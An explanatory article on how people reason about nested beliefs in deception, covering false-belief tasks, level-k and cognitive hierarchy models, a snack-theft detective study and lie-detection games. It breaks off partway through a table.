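# Limits of recursive mental simulation in reasoning about deception

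## What does it mean to think about what someone thinks you think?

Recursive mental simulation means working out what someone thinks another person is thinking, where that other person is often oneself. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand has predicted how the opponent will interpret the bet. The opponent knows that players bluff, and so tries to work out what the bettor wanted the bet to suggest. The logic of the game doesn't limit how many layers this reasoning can have, but people usually stop after a few. Psychologists, economists, logicians and computer scientists have studied why people stop there and whether seeing through a trick is harder than planning one, but they have worked mostly separately and used conflicting terminology.

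Thinking about what someone thinks you think depends on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in a paper on chimpanzees. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferences about them yield predictions. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a caged human actor struggling to reach some bananas. After each videotape, she chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that she thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them.

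They also described a simpler explanation, which they called empathy. Sarah might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done there, with no idea of what the actor knew. Changing the actor would help separate the two accounts, since empathy alone predicts the same choice whoever is on the screen. The banana test could not distinguish between them. According to the OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, primatologists answered no to the question about chimpanzees and set it aside for a time, and developmental psychologists took it up for children instead.

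### Beliefs about beliefs

A child who predicts that someone will look for chocolate where it really is may be thinking only about where the chocolate is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner therefore built their 1983 test on a false belief. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, his mother moves it to a drawer, and children are asked where Maxi will look when he returns. Wimmer and Perner told children two such stories. According to the abstract on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original location in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

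Deception was part of this research from the start. Later in the stories, the returning character wants either to mislead a rival about the object's location or to help a friend find it. He still believes the object is in the old place, so he will send the friend there and the rival to the new place, where the object actually is. Of the children who had answered the first question correctly, 85% also got this right, regardless of age. They could follow a plan to deceive that would fail because the planner was wrong about where the object was.

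Later work has cast doubt on how much the two-place version proves. A child may understand only that Maxi did not see the move and so will look in the wrong place, which is enough to pass when there is only one wrong place. *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that researchers who added a third hiding place found that children do not reliably understand false beliefs until six or seven.

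Perner and Wimmer added a second level of belief in 1985. In their story, retold in *Theory of Mind, Personal Epistemology, and Science Learning*, John and Mary want to buy ice cream from a van in the park. John learns that the van has moved to the church. Mary learns it too, but John does not know that she has. To work out that John thinks Mary will go to the park, a child has to represent John's mistaken belief about what Mary thinks. The depth of the reasoning is the number of nested mental states that a reasoner attributes to others, not counting the reasoner's own thinking. Maxi's story has depth one, and the story of John and Mary has depth two.

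A wrong answer to the ice-cream question is hard to interpret. The van is at the church and Mary will really go there, so a child who answers "the church" may be ignoring beliefs altogether, or may be considering what Mary thinks but not what John thinks she thinks. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses a story in which these two errors lead to different answers. Murat leaves chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, and Murat sees her through the window without her noticing. While both children are away, their mother moves it to the TV stand. Asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, a child who reports the chocolate's real location says the TV stand, a child who considers only Murat's belief says the toy box, and a child who works out what Ayla thinks Murat believes says the drawer.

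Of 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% answered correctly. Among the wrong answers, 65% named the toy box and 29% the TV stand. So most of these children were reasoning about a mind but stopped one layer short. This pattern is uncertain, because Arslan and colleagues cite preliminary results from another group in which about 60% of children of the same age gave the object's real location.

### Lying and deceiving

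To deceive someone is to act so as to make them believe something the actor thinks is false. Lying is one way to do this. A statement meant as a lie can turn out to be true, as van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge (2020) show in *Editors’ Review and Introduction* with a story by Sartre, in which a prisoner misleads his captors by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, who turns out to be there. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, accordingly define lying as uttering a sentence while believing it false and intending someone else to believe it.

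People often deceive without lying. A person can pretend not to see a friend leaving a bar, or say something true that they expect the listener to draw a false conclusion from, such as "I was at the library this morning" to someone who will assume they were there all day. Children hiding a toy begin at around four to choose false tracks when they want to mislead, according to *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*. Their reasoning has depth one: the seeker will think the toy is under the cup where the tracks go.

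Some definitions of lying add a further layer by requiring that the speaker intend the listener to believe that the speaker believes the statement. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show why the difference matters with an example in which Alice tells Carol that Bob is a spy. Both women know that he is not, but neither knows that the other knows. Carol's opinion of Bob does not change, but she wrongly concludes that Alice is mistaken about him. Alice has therefore deceived Carol only about what Alice herself believes.

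### A hider, a seeker and two boxes

A small game shows how the layers build up. Ann hides a coin in a red or blue box, and Ben may open one box. If he finds the coin, he wins; otherwise, Ann wins. Suppose that when Ann doesn't think about Ben, she uses the red box because it is nearer.

| Level | Player | The player's thought | Choice | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ann | none about Ben | hides in red | 0 |
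| 1 | Ben | "Ann uses red" | opens red | 0 |
| 2 | Ann | "Ben thinks I use red" | hides in blue | 1 |
| 3 | Ben | "Ann thinks I think she uses red" | opens blue | 2 |
| 4 | Ann | "Ben thinks I think he thinks I use red" | hides in red | 3 |

Each time the chain returns to the same player, that player's best choice switches to the other box. At level 4, Ann again puts the coin in the red box, where she would have put it without thinking at all, so a level-1 Ben who has only noticed her habit will find it. Reasoning through more levels therefore does not help by itself. Ann gains by being exactly one level ahead of Ben, but she cannot see which level he is on.

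The chain exists because each player's reward depends on what the other does. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, who used the same game in experiments, explain in *The Social Bayesian Brain* (2014) that if your action affects my reward, then what I believe you will do helps you to predict me. No pair of definite choices ends the chain, because one player would always rather have switched. If both pick the same colour, that player is Ann, and if they pick different colours, it is Ben.

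The way out is to stop being predictable. Let *q* be the probability that Ann uses red and *p* the probability that Ben opens red. Ann keeps the coin when the colours differ, which happens with probability

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*.

If *q* is one half, Ann keeps the coin with probability one half whatever Ben does. If *q* is higher, Ben can open red every time, and Ann keeps the coin with probability 1 − *q*, which is less than half. If *q* is lower, he can open blue every time, and her chance is again less than half. The same argument holds for Ben. The only Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, is for both to choose at random with equal probability. If a hider chooses the box by tossing a fair coin, a seeker can't predict her choice by simulating her reasoning.

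People are poor at behaving randomly, however; they tend to alternate too often. An opponent can learn such patterns, and Devaine and colleagues wrote computer players to do so. Their "0-ToM" player tracks how often the opponent picks each option and responds to that, without modelling the opponent's thinking. The "1-ToM" player treats its opponent as a 0-ToM player who is tracking its moves, and tries to stay ahead of the tracking. Human participants played these programs under two descriptions of the same task. They won against the mentalising programs when they believed they were playing hide-and-seek against other people, but lost when the task was presented as a choice between two slot machines. The analysis covered only 26 people, but the choices and feedback were identical under both descriptions, so the difference has to come from what the players thought they were facing.

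### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

Economists turned chains like Ann and Ben's into a general model, level-k reasoning. A level-0 player acts without strategy. A level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on up. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write the rule as

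*a*(*k*) = BR(*a*(*k* − 1)),

where *a*(*k*) is the choice at level *k* and BR stands for "best response to".

The rule predicts a choice from a level, but researchers usually want to infer the level from an observed choice. They cannot do this in the two-box game, because if Ann uses the red box she may be at level 0, 4 or 8. Zhang and Sarkar point out that in any game with a limited set of whole-number choices, the sequence of best choices must eventually repeat like this or settle on a single answer, so the game can reveal levels only up to some maximum. They designed a five-player game in which the successive best choices are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13 before the sequence returns to 20. A single choice in this game identifies the player's level, from 0 to 9, provided that the player is following the model.

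Level-k players hold an odd opinion of other people, namely that everyone else sits exactly one level below them. In the cognitive hierarchy, a variant from Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, each player responds instead to a mixture of all the lower levels. For the share of players at level *k* they use the Poisson distribution:

*f*(*k*) = *e*<sup>−*τ*</sup> *τ*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

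The formula's single parameter, *τ* (tau), is the average level. Each further step requires all the computation of the steps below it plus more, so if working memory is the constraint, fewer and fewer players should go on. Camerer and colleagues therefore set the ratio of level-*k* players to level-(*k* − 1) players at *τ*/*k*, which shrinks as *k* rises. When *τ* is 1.5, which they found suits many games, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3, with about 7% at higher levels. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 or 1, and so believes the population is 40% level 0 and 60% level 1.

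The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models make different predictions for a guessing game in which many players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player picks 33. A level-2 player in the level-k model expects everyone else to pick 33 and so picks 22. In the cognitive hierarchy, the same player expects a mix of 50s and 33s and picks about 27. Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that the two models often fit the data about equally well. They prefer their own cognitive hierarchy model partly because its high-level players have a nearly accurate picture of the population, whereas in level-k the picture gets less accurate the more steps a player reasons.

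Both models depend heavily on how a level-0 player chooses. Camerer and colleagues assume, as a placeholder, that the choice is random. In the two-box game, that assumption would leave Ben no habit to exploit at level 1 and Ann nothing to counter at level 2, so players at every level would choose at random. The recursive reasoning starts only if someone favours one box, or is thought to.

### Simulation and inverse planning

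Level-k models specify what a player at each level will choose, but not how a person arrives at that choice. One possible method is simulation, in which Ann imagines being Ben, with his information and his wish to find the coin, and sees what she would do. This is close to what Premack and Woodruff called empathy, except that Ann must also set aside what she knows and Ben does not.

Simulation predicts an action from a mental state, while in inverse planning an observer infers the mental state from an action or its traces by working out which plan would have produced them. Cooperative games need both. *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication* models a wordless game in which a sender takes the receiver's perspective to choose a signal, and the receiver takes the sender's perspective to guess which goal would have led to that choice.

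Deception complicates the backward step. Suppose Ben is looking for a coin and finds footprints leading to the red box. An innocent hider might have left them by accident, but a devious one might have made them on purpose and hidden the coin in the blue box. If eighty of every hundred hiders are innocent and leave footprints one time in ten, while the other twenty are devious and always lay a false trail, Ben should expect eight honest trails for every twenty false ones. He should therefore open the blue box, even though most hiders are innocent. To work this out, he has to consider the devious hider's plan, which relies on a prediction about how Ben will interpret the footprints.

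### Converting between counts

Premack and Woodruff remarked in passing that "only about four steps" of embedding make people uncomfortable. They did not specify whether the four include the thinker's own thought, and many later figures are similarly unclear. Story tasks count the states that the reader attributes to characters. Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist, popularised "orders of intentionality", which often add the reader's own thought. Game theorists include the player's own belief, so a second-order belief, a belief about another player's belief, has depth one. The two thoughts in the table come from levels 2 and 3 of the game with the boxes.

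| Way of counting | Ann thinks: "Ben thinks I use red" | Ben thinks: "Ann thinks I think she uses red" |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 |
| Story tasks | first-order | second-order |
| Devaine and colleagues' computer players | 1-ToM | 2-ToM |
| Orders of intentionality, with the reasoner's own thought | second order | third order |
| Beliefs in game theory | second-order belief | third-order belief |
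| Nesting of "believes" in logic | 2 | 3 |
| Level-k | level 2 | level 3 |

Two of the rows need care. Logicians traditionally count every "knows" or "believes", so "Ann knows that she knows" counts as two even though it involves only Ann's mind. Top and colleagues count only switches from one person's perspective to another's, which agrees with depth. Level-k counts steps of best response, and a level converts into a depth only if the player reached the choice by thinking about minds. In the guessing game, someone could multiply 50 by two thirds twice without thinking about anyone. The level at which nested beliefs begin is also debatable. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) puts it at level 3, on the grounds that a level-1 player can only believe that the others are all at level 0, so a level-2 player has nothing to work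 out about a level-1 player's beliefs.

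## Are people better at planning a deception than at reasoning about one?

In *Leave a trace*, a Stanford University study, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people either to plan the theft of a snack or, as detectives, to identify the thief from the crumbs. They concluded that people are adept at acting as deceptive suspects but "may struggle to reason about them", which they took as a sign of possible limits in recursive theory of mind. Their evidence that people can plan such a theft is fairly good, but their evidence that detectives struggle is much weaker. It rests mainly on the detectives' uncertainty, and a detective who reasoned perfectly about a deceiver should be uncertain too.

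### Two flatmates and a pile of crumbs

The experiments use floor plans of a flat, divided into tiles. Two flatmates, A and B, start in different rooms. One of them walks to the fridge, takes a snack and walks back, dropping crumbs somewhere on the return trip. A participant playing the suspect draws the route. A participant playing the detective sees where the crumbs fell and judges which flatmate took the snack.

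Half the participants playing suspects and half of those playing detectives read that a flatmate was getting a snack. The others read that the flatmate was stealing it and wanted to avoid leaving incriminating evidence. Teo and colleagues call the suspects and detectives in the innocent version naive, because the suspect has nothing to hide and the detective assumes this. A sophisticated suspect plans a route that will mislead a naive detective, and a sophisticated detective allows for this.

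Juries sometimes face the sophisticated detective's problem. Teo and colleagues give the example of O. J. Simpson's trial, where the defence argued that police had planted evidence, including Simpson's blood. The jurors had to consider how likely the blood evidence was if Simpson was guilty, and how likely it was if someone wanted them to think he was guilty.

### From the naive suspect to the sophisticated detective

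Teo and colleagues wrote a computer model of all four characters, the recursive simulation model, which builds each one out of the one before. A suspect chooses among possible paths by their cost:

*C*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>, *p*) = *w* · len(*p*) + (1 − *w*) · accusation(*s*<sub>*k*−1</sub>)

*C* is the cost of path *p* to a suspect *s* at level *k*, and len(*p*) is the path's length, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The accusation term is the probability that a detective one level down would accuse this suspect, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The weight *w* sets how much the suspect cares about a short walk compared with avoiding accusation.

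The chain starts with a level-0 detective who ignores the crumbs and accuses each flatmate with equal probability. No route is safer than any other against this detective, so a level-1 (naive) suspect considers only the length of the route and walks straight home.

Suspects in the model choose each path with a probability proportional to exp(−*C*/*τ*), where *C* is the path's cost and *τ* is called the temperature. At a low temperature, a suspect almost always takes the lowest-cost path, while a higher temperature spreads the choices over higher-cost paths as well.

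The naive detective works backwards from the crumbs by simulating naive suspects. For each flatmate, the detective needs the probability of finding crumbs on tile *e*, which is proportional to

Σ<sub>*p* through *e*</sub> (1 / len(*p*)) · exp(−*C*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>, *p*) / *τ*).

The sum runs over every path that crosses the tile. Each path counts according to how likely the suspect is to choose it, divided by its length, because the crumbs are equally likely to fall anywhere along it. (The formula in the paper has *k* − 1 in the cost, but its description of each detective uses the suspect's own level, as here.) In practice the model samples 1,000 paths for each suspect and leaves out any that cross the same tile twice. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into an accusation:

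Pr(*s*<sub>*k*</sub> | *e*) ∝ Pr(*e* | *s*<sub>*k*</sub>) · Pr(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Suppose A's shortest way home is 5 tiles and B's is 10, and the crumbs lie on a tile both would cross. A would drop crumbs there with probability 1/5 and B with probability 1/10. If both were equally likely to want a snack, the naive detective should be two-thirds sure it was A.

A sophisticated suspect, at level 2, includes this detective's verdict in the cost of each path. Suppose the direct route has a length score of 0.1 and an accusation score of 0.4, because crumbs on it would almost certainly point to A. A detour past B's door has a length score of 0.3 and an accusation score of −0.1. With *w* at 0.7, the direct route costs 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19 and the detour costs 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the detour has the slightly lower cost. A naive suspect considers only length, so it would compare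 0.07 with 0.21 and take the direct route.

The sophisticated detective applies Bayes' rule again, this time simulating sophisticated suspects, who simulate a naive detective, who simulates naive suspects. The model puts the sophisticated suspect and the sophisticated detective at the same level, *k* = 2, but the suspect's thought ("the detective will think it was B") has depth one, while the detective's ("the thief wants me to think it was B") has depth two. If detectives do worse than suspects, the reason could therefore be the difficulty of working backwards or the difficulty of an extra layer, and the study cannot separate the two.

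### What the suspects did

In the first experiment, 100 people recruited through Prolific, an online service, played the suspect, 50 in each version. They drew routes by clicking on neighbouring tiles. In each of nine flats, they drew a trip to the fridge and a trip back for each flatmate, making 36 routes per person. Those planning a theft knew that crumbs would fall on the way back, but not where.

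Participants planning a theft drew longer return routes than innocent participants, by 2.15 tiles on average (95% interval 1.36 to 2.95), and tended to wander around the kitchen before going home. The two groups' routes to the fridge were about the same length. Crumbs fall only on the way back, so someone thinking about the evidence has no reason to change the outward trip. If the word "steal" had simply made people draw furtive-looking routes, the outward trips should have been longer too.

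The recursive model also lengthened the return trip, but by 4.50 tiles, about twice as much as people did. To test whether the model put suspects in the right places, Teo and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn its map of visited tiles into the participants' map. By this measure, the recursive model was closer to people than a "uniform" model, which picks all possible paths with equal probability.

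It is less clear whether this makes people good at deception. The participants changed their routes sensibly, but the study did not measure whether the changes worked, which would require showing detectives the crumbs from these routes and counting how often they accused the wrong flatmate. A roundabout route can also help a thief who hasn't thought about framing anyone, because it spreads the possible crumbs over more of the flat. The instructions had warned participants about leaving obvious evidence, so they didn't have to realise for themselves that a detective would look for it, but they did have to work out which tiles would be incriminating.

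Teo and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When it played a suspect, only 28% of its answers were valid paths. Most of the others broke the rules, for instance by going through walls. The valid paths for a theft were not longer than those for an innocent snack. These results are now only of historical interest.

### What the detectives concluded

The second experiment had another 100 participants, again 50 in each version. They began by drawing routes for six scenes as suspects, so the sophisticated detectives had just planned thefts themselves. They then judged 27 scenes, three for each flat, by moving a slider between "definitely agent A" and "definitely agent B", with "uncertain" at the midpoint.

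Detectives who had read about a theft placed the slider an average of 10.28 points closer to the midpoint than those who had read about an innocent snack (95% interval 7.13 to 13.57). The scale extends 50 points on either side of the midpoint. If the slider is read as a probability, a 10-point shift is the difference between being 90% and 80% sure of a suspect.

Teo and colleagues had predicted this shift because the routes of sophisticated suspects should reveal less about who took them. In their discussion they also suggest that the shift may have come from the difficulty of simulating a possibly dishonest suspect, which could have made the detectives' simulations noisy or led the detectives to prefer simpler strategies. In their abstract they acknowledge that alternative explanations exist, but they were less cautious on their conference poster, where they wrote that the detectives' uncertainty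 "suggests limits in recursive reasoning".

### How sure should a detective be?

Suppose that crumbs turn up near A's room. If naive suspects leave crumbs there with probability 0.9 when A is the one who took the snack and 0.1 when B is, and both flatmates are equally likely to have taken it, the probability that it was A is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

Now suppose that both flatmates take detours when they steal. A avoids A's own door more often, and B sometimes walks past it on purpose. The two probabilities might then be 0.6 and 0.4, and the detective should be only 60% sure that it was A. Being less sure is correct here because the detours make the crumbs less informative, and a detective who still felt 90% sure would be making a mistake.

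The drop from 90% to 60% may understate the loss. Crumbs near A's room favour A by nine to one if they are innocent, but by only three to two if a thief left them. If the same flatmate stole a snack on several occasions, independently choosing a route each time, the detective would need to find crumbs near A's room after five or six thefts to be about 90% sure again.

Deceit does not always have this effect. If the flatmates overdid it, so that crumbs near A's room had probability 0.4 when A was the thief and 0.6 when B was, an ideal detective would be 60% sure that it was B. The evidence is worthless only when the two probabilities are equal. Thieves who want to tell the detective nothing should therefore choose routes that leave crumbs in any place equally often whoever the thief is, much as Ann does best by hiding her coin at random. Long detours are a disadvantage in the flat, so most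 thieves will stop short of that.

The better suspects are at covering their tracks, the less even a perfect detective can conclude. If people are good at planning thefts, we should expect detectives to be uncertain, which makes it hard to treat the two experiments as showing a gap between planning and detecting.

It isn't even clear that the detectives were too uncertain. In the example, the right response to deceit was to move 30 points towards the midpoint, so people who moved only 10 would have remained too confident. Judging whether the participants adjusted too much or too little requires knowing how far they should have moved in these 27 scenes.

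### Did the detectives use a simpler rule?

The case for a limit depends more on a comparison of models. Teo and colleagues tested which of several models, including the recursive, uniform and heuristic models, best predicted the detectives' average judgment of each scene. In the uniform model, suspects take any possible path with equal probability, so its verdict is the same whether or not there was a theft. The heuristic model is a linear regression on four distances, from each flatmate to the fridge and to the crumbs, and works without simulating anyone.

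Two other models, called "empirical," replace simulated paths with the ones people drew in the first experiment. The matched version uses thieves' paths to predict the sophisticated detectives and innocent paths to predict the naive ones. The mismatched version swaps them.

The table gives each model's score on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better. It also gives the correlation between the model's predictions and the average judgments.

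| Model | AIC, naive detectives | AIC, sophisticated detectives | Correlation, naive | Correlation, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive simulation | 206.22 | 203.02 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Uniform simulation | 200.85 | 203.24 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Distance heuristic | 207.16 | 184.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Empirical, matched | 239.43 | 241.10 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Empirical, mismatched | 247.85 | 245.34 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

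For sophisticated detectives, the distance heuristic fitted best by a wide margin. This could support the view that people gave up on recursive reasoning and instead looked at how close the crumbs were to each room, hedging because they had heard about a theft.

The results for naive detectives count against that argument. The uniform model fit their judgments better than the recursive model did, even though their task requires no reasoning about deception. So a model that leaves out the suspects' planning can fit best even when that planning is simple. The most likely reason is that the scenes did not separate the models well. Crumbs near A's room usually point to A under every model, and several models had correlations above 0.9 with the judgments.

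The heuristic also had an advantage because it was a regression on the detectives' own answers, so fitting could make its judgments stronger or weaker overall to match theirs. The recursive model had two adjustable parameters, but neither simply rescales its answers. For sophisticated detectives, the heuristic's typical error was 6.86 slider points, against 11.75 for the recursive model, although their correlations with the detectives' judgments were nearly equal. Because correlation ignores scale, most of the difference between the two models must lie in how confident the judgments were, and comparatively little in which flatmate the crumbs pointed to.

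The two simple accounts cannot explain everything either. The uniform model makes the same prediction in both versions, so it cannot produce the 10-point shift. The heuristic can match the shift only because its regression is fitted to separate answers from each version. The detectives clearly responded to the possibility of deceit, but they might have done so either by simulating a thief's plans or by applying a general rule such as "be less sure when someone may be hiding something".

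These two possibilities predict different judgments in different scenes. If detectives follow a general rule, their judgments should shrink towards the midpoint by about the same proportion in every scene. If they simulate thieves, they should remain confident when B could reach the crumbs' location only by an implausibly long detour, and become much less confident when a small detour would be enough to frame A.

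The fitted temperatures offer another check on the idea that simulations become noisier at greater depth. The recursive model best matched the suspects' routes at temperatures of 0.01 for naive suspects and 0.05 for sophisticated ones, and the detectives' judgments at 0.05 and 0.2. The judgments therefore fit a noisier model of suspects than the routes did, but the temperature rose fivefold in the innocent version and only fourfold in the theft version. If depth caused the noise, the increase should have been larger for thefts. This comparison is rough because the other parameter also changed and the two experiments used different measures of fit.

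### A mystery without a culprit

Teo and colleagues do not report how often detectives were right, which would be the most direct measure of whether detectives struggle. The scenes had no correct answers, because no flatmate had actually walked a route and dropped the crumbs. The researchers instead chose the crumbs' positions to produce a wide range of predictions from their models.

The same laboratory had measured accuracy in an earlier version of the task without deceit. In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues (2024) showed 90 people 20 scenes in which one of two flatmates, known to the researchers, had taken a snack or watched television. Participants saw evidence such as crumbs, heard the sounds of the event, or received both. On a scale where 50 means complete uncertainty and 100 means certainty about the right person, they averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and 69 with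 both.

Those scores are low even though nobody was trying to mislead anyone. In some scenes the evidence fitted either flatmate equally well, so no detective could have done much better than guessing. Accuracy on the theft task would therefore need to be compared with that of the best possible detective in each version, to measure how far people fall short and whether the gap widens when suspects are deceptive.

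The empirical models come closest to providing such a benchmark, because they show what a detective should conclude if thieves behave as the participants in the first experiment did. These results support Teo and colleagues' conclusion more than their main comparison does. Naive detectives' judgments had a correlation of 0.78 with the conclusions that follow from real innocent paths. Sophisticated detectives' judgments had a correlation of only 0.56 with the conclusions that follow from real thieves' paths, but 0.76 with those that follow from innocent paths. This pattern would appear if people who had been warned about a theft still reasoned as though the thief had walked straight home, only with less confidence.

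But the thieves' paths may also be a poor guide because the data are sparse. Only 50 people drew them, and they spread over more of the flat, so there would have been few paths through many of the tiles. Teo and colleagues note that participants avoided zigzags, which left gaps where a thief could easily have walked. Such gaps would lower the correlation with anyone's judgments, and the thieves' paths did predict naive detectives' judgments equally badly, with a correlation of 0.56. More drawings of the same flats would help decide between the two explanations. With enough of them, researchers could take crumbs from real thieves' routes, show them to new detectives and compare the verdicts with the truth.

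Games about lying already have a known true answer. In one, reported in *Inferring truth from lies* (Oey and Vul, 2022), players who received a false count of marbles corrected it in the opposite direction from the sender's goal, and corrected it more when lying had little downside for the sender.

### Follow-up tests

Teo and colleagues propose changing the rooms and furniture so that the distance between the crumbs and each flatmate no longer identifies the culprit. For example, a wall might make the nearer flatmate's route much longer. A detective could then avoid accusing the wrong person by simulating routes instead of relying on distance.

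*Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) reports an experiment of this kind without deception. Forty people saw 23 small rooms, each containing a single pile of cookie crumbs. They had to infer which corner a visitor was heading for and, in rooms with several doors, which door the visitor had used. The right corner was not always the one closest to the crumbs, but participants' judgments still correlated at 0.94 with those of a model that reconstructs the visitor's likely paths. People can therefore work backwards from crumbs to a plan when the scene requires it. The experiment did not test whether they can still do so when the plan includes a prediction about them.

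Another proposal is to raise the stakes. Teo and colleagues paid participants by the hour and report no bonus for naming the right flatmate. They suggest rewarding success or penalizing false accusations might lead people to simulate more. If people did simulate more, the simple strategies in the original study would look like a way of saving effort rather than the best people can do.

They would also like to add sound. A thief who knows that the detective can hear footsteps should plan differently, because a long detour that hides the crumbs' origin also takes more steps. *Whodunnit?* included one similar scene, though without a deceptive motive. The crumbs lay closer to one flatmate, but the recording had many more steps back from the fridge than to it, so either flatmate could have wandered. Wu and colleagues found that participants who had both kinds of evidence largely failed to take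 the sound into account. Although this was only one scene, it suggests that people may overlook a detour even when they can hear it.

*Action understanding with presentational goals* (Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, examines the related question of whether people can tell what impression someone is trying to give. In its stories, Red chooses between an apple and an orange before Green does. In one story, both prefer apples. Red takes the apple when nobody else is there, but takes the orange when a third character, Purple, is watching. The 100 participants judged how Red felt about Green, how much Red cared what Purple thought, and what Red wanted Purple to think.

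To answer the last question, a participant has to have a thought such as "Red wants Purple to think that Red likes Green", which has depth three. Btesh and colleagues built a model that simulates Red simulating Purple, and its answers to this question correlated at 0.96 with participants' answers across the 16 stories. People also recognised the reverse case, in which Red is kind in private and selfish in front of Purple, and inferred that Red liked Green and wanted to hide it. The researchers concluded that human social cognition "generally handles this recursion". This is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit at depth two, the depth of the sophisticated detective.

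However, the tasks differ in ways that could matter. Btesh and colleagues' participants saw Red act both with and without an audience. If Red behaved differently in front of Purple, that was a strong clue, and participants could use it without simulating Purple. The snack detectives couldn't make this comparison because they never saw how a flatmate walked home with nothing to hide. They also had to infer the action from its traces before they could consider the motive.

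A regression on simple features of the stories predicted participants' average answers about as well as the recursive model did when both were tested on stories left out of the fitting. The recursive model better predicted the spread of answers, which in some stories formed two separate clusters. Part of that advantage arose because the regression could only produce a single bell-shaped cluster around each average. A fairer comparison would use the same simple features with a more flexible model of how people's answers vary.

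## Do people who may be lied to consider what the liar expects of them?

Games about lying, unlike the snack-theft scenes, let an experimenter work out what the receiver should have done. In one such game, Jawer, Nielsen and Weizsäcker (2024, *Attempting to detect a lie*) found that receivers were more likely to trust a message when they thought the sender was counting on their trust, which is the reverse of what they should do. In another, Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022, *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*) concluded that people catch lies by working out how a liar would think. These results conflict less than they seem to, because receivers in the second game considered what the sender wanted and what was likely to be true, which they could do without considering what the sender expected of them.

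### Two tables and one winner

Jawer and colleagues borrowed their game from *Beliefs and truth-telling* (Peeters, Vorsatz and Walzl, 2012). A computer picks Table A or Table B with equal probability and shows its choice only to the sender. The sender tells the receiver which table it was, truthfully or not, and the receiver then picks option A or option B. The receiver wins if the option matches the table, and otherwise the sender wins. In Jawer and colleagues' version, the winner gets 12 euros and the loser 4.

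| | Receiver picks option A | Receiver picks option B |
|---|---|---|
| Table A | sender 4, receiver 12 | sender 12, receiver 4 |
| Table B | sender 12, receiver 4 | sender 4, receiver 12 |

This game adds a message to the one with the coin and the two boxes. Ann sends the message and Ben receives it. Ben wins if Ann tells the truth and he follows her message, or if she lies and he goes against it. As before, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, so Ben learns nothing from the message.

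If Ann does have an opinion about what Ben will do, she should act on it. Suppose she thinks he will follow her message with probability *p*. Telling the truth then earns her, on average,

4*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 − 8*p*

euros, and lying earns her

12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 8*p*.

Lying is better whenever *p* is above one half. Let *r* be the probability that the message is true. Ben earns 4 + 8*r* by following the message and 12 − 8*r* by going against it, so he should follow it only if *r* is above one half.

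Ben can't see the table, but he can consider what Ann expects him to do, and he should do the opposite. If he thinks she puts the chance of his following at 80%, he should realise that she expects 10.40 euros from a lie and only 5.60 from the truth, so he should expect a lie and choose the other option. If he thinks she expects him to be suspicious, he should expect the truth and follow. Ben's belief about what Ann expects is a second-order belief, with depth one.

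Real senders may dislike lying, and both senders and receivers choose a little erratically. Jawer and colleagues therefore tested only the predicted direction of the relationship. The more strongly receivers believe that the sender expects them to follow the message, the less often they should follow it.

### Receivers trusted when they thought the sender expected it

The 251 participants played once in each role, in random order, and learned nothing about the first game before playing the second. The main analysis used only the first role each person played, which gave 123 senders and 128 receivers. After choosing, senders estimated how likely the receiver was to follow the message, and receivers estimated how likely the message was to be true. Each then guessed the partner's estimate. More accurate answers gave a better chance of winning 12 euros.

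About two thirds of senders told the truth, and about two thirds of receivers followed the message. Receivers could also answer the nested question sensibly. On average, they guessed that senders put the chance of being followed at 53%, close to the senders' real average of 50%. The problems appear in the relationships between each person's answers, which the table shows as correlations. A correlation is positive when two answers tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. "Choice" means telling the truth for senders and following the message for receivers.

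| Answers compared | Senders, expected sign | Senders, found | Receivers, expected sign | Receivers, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
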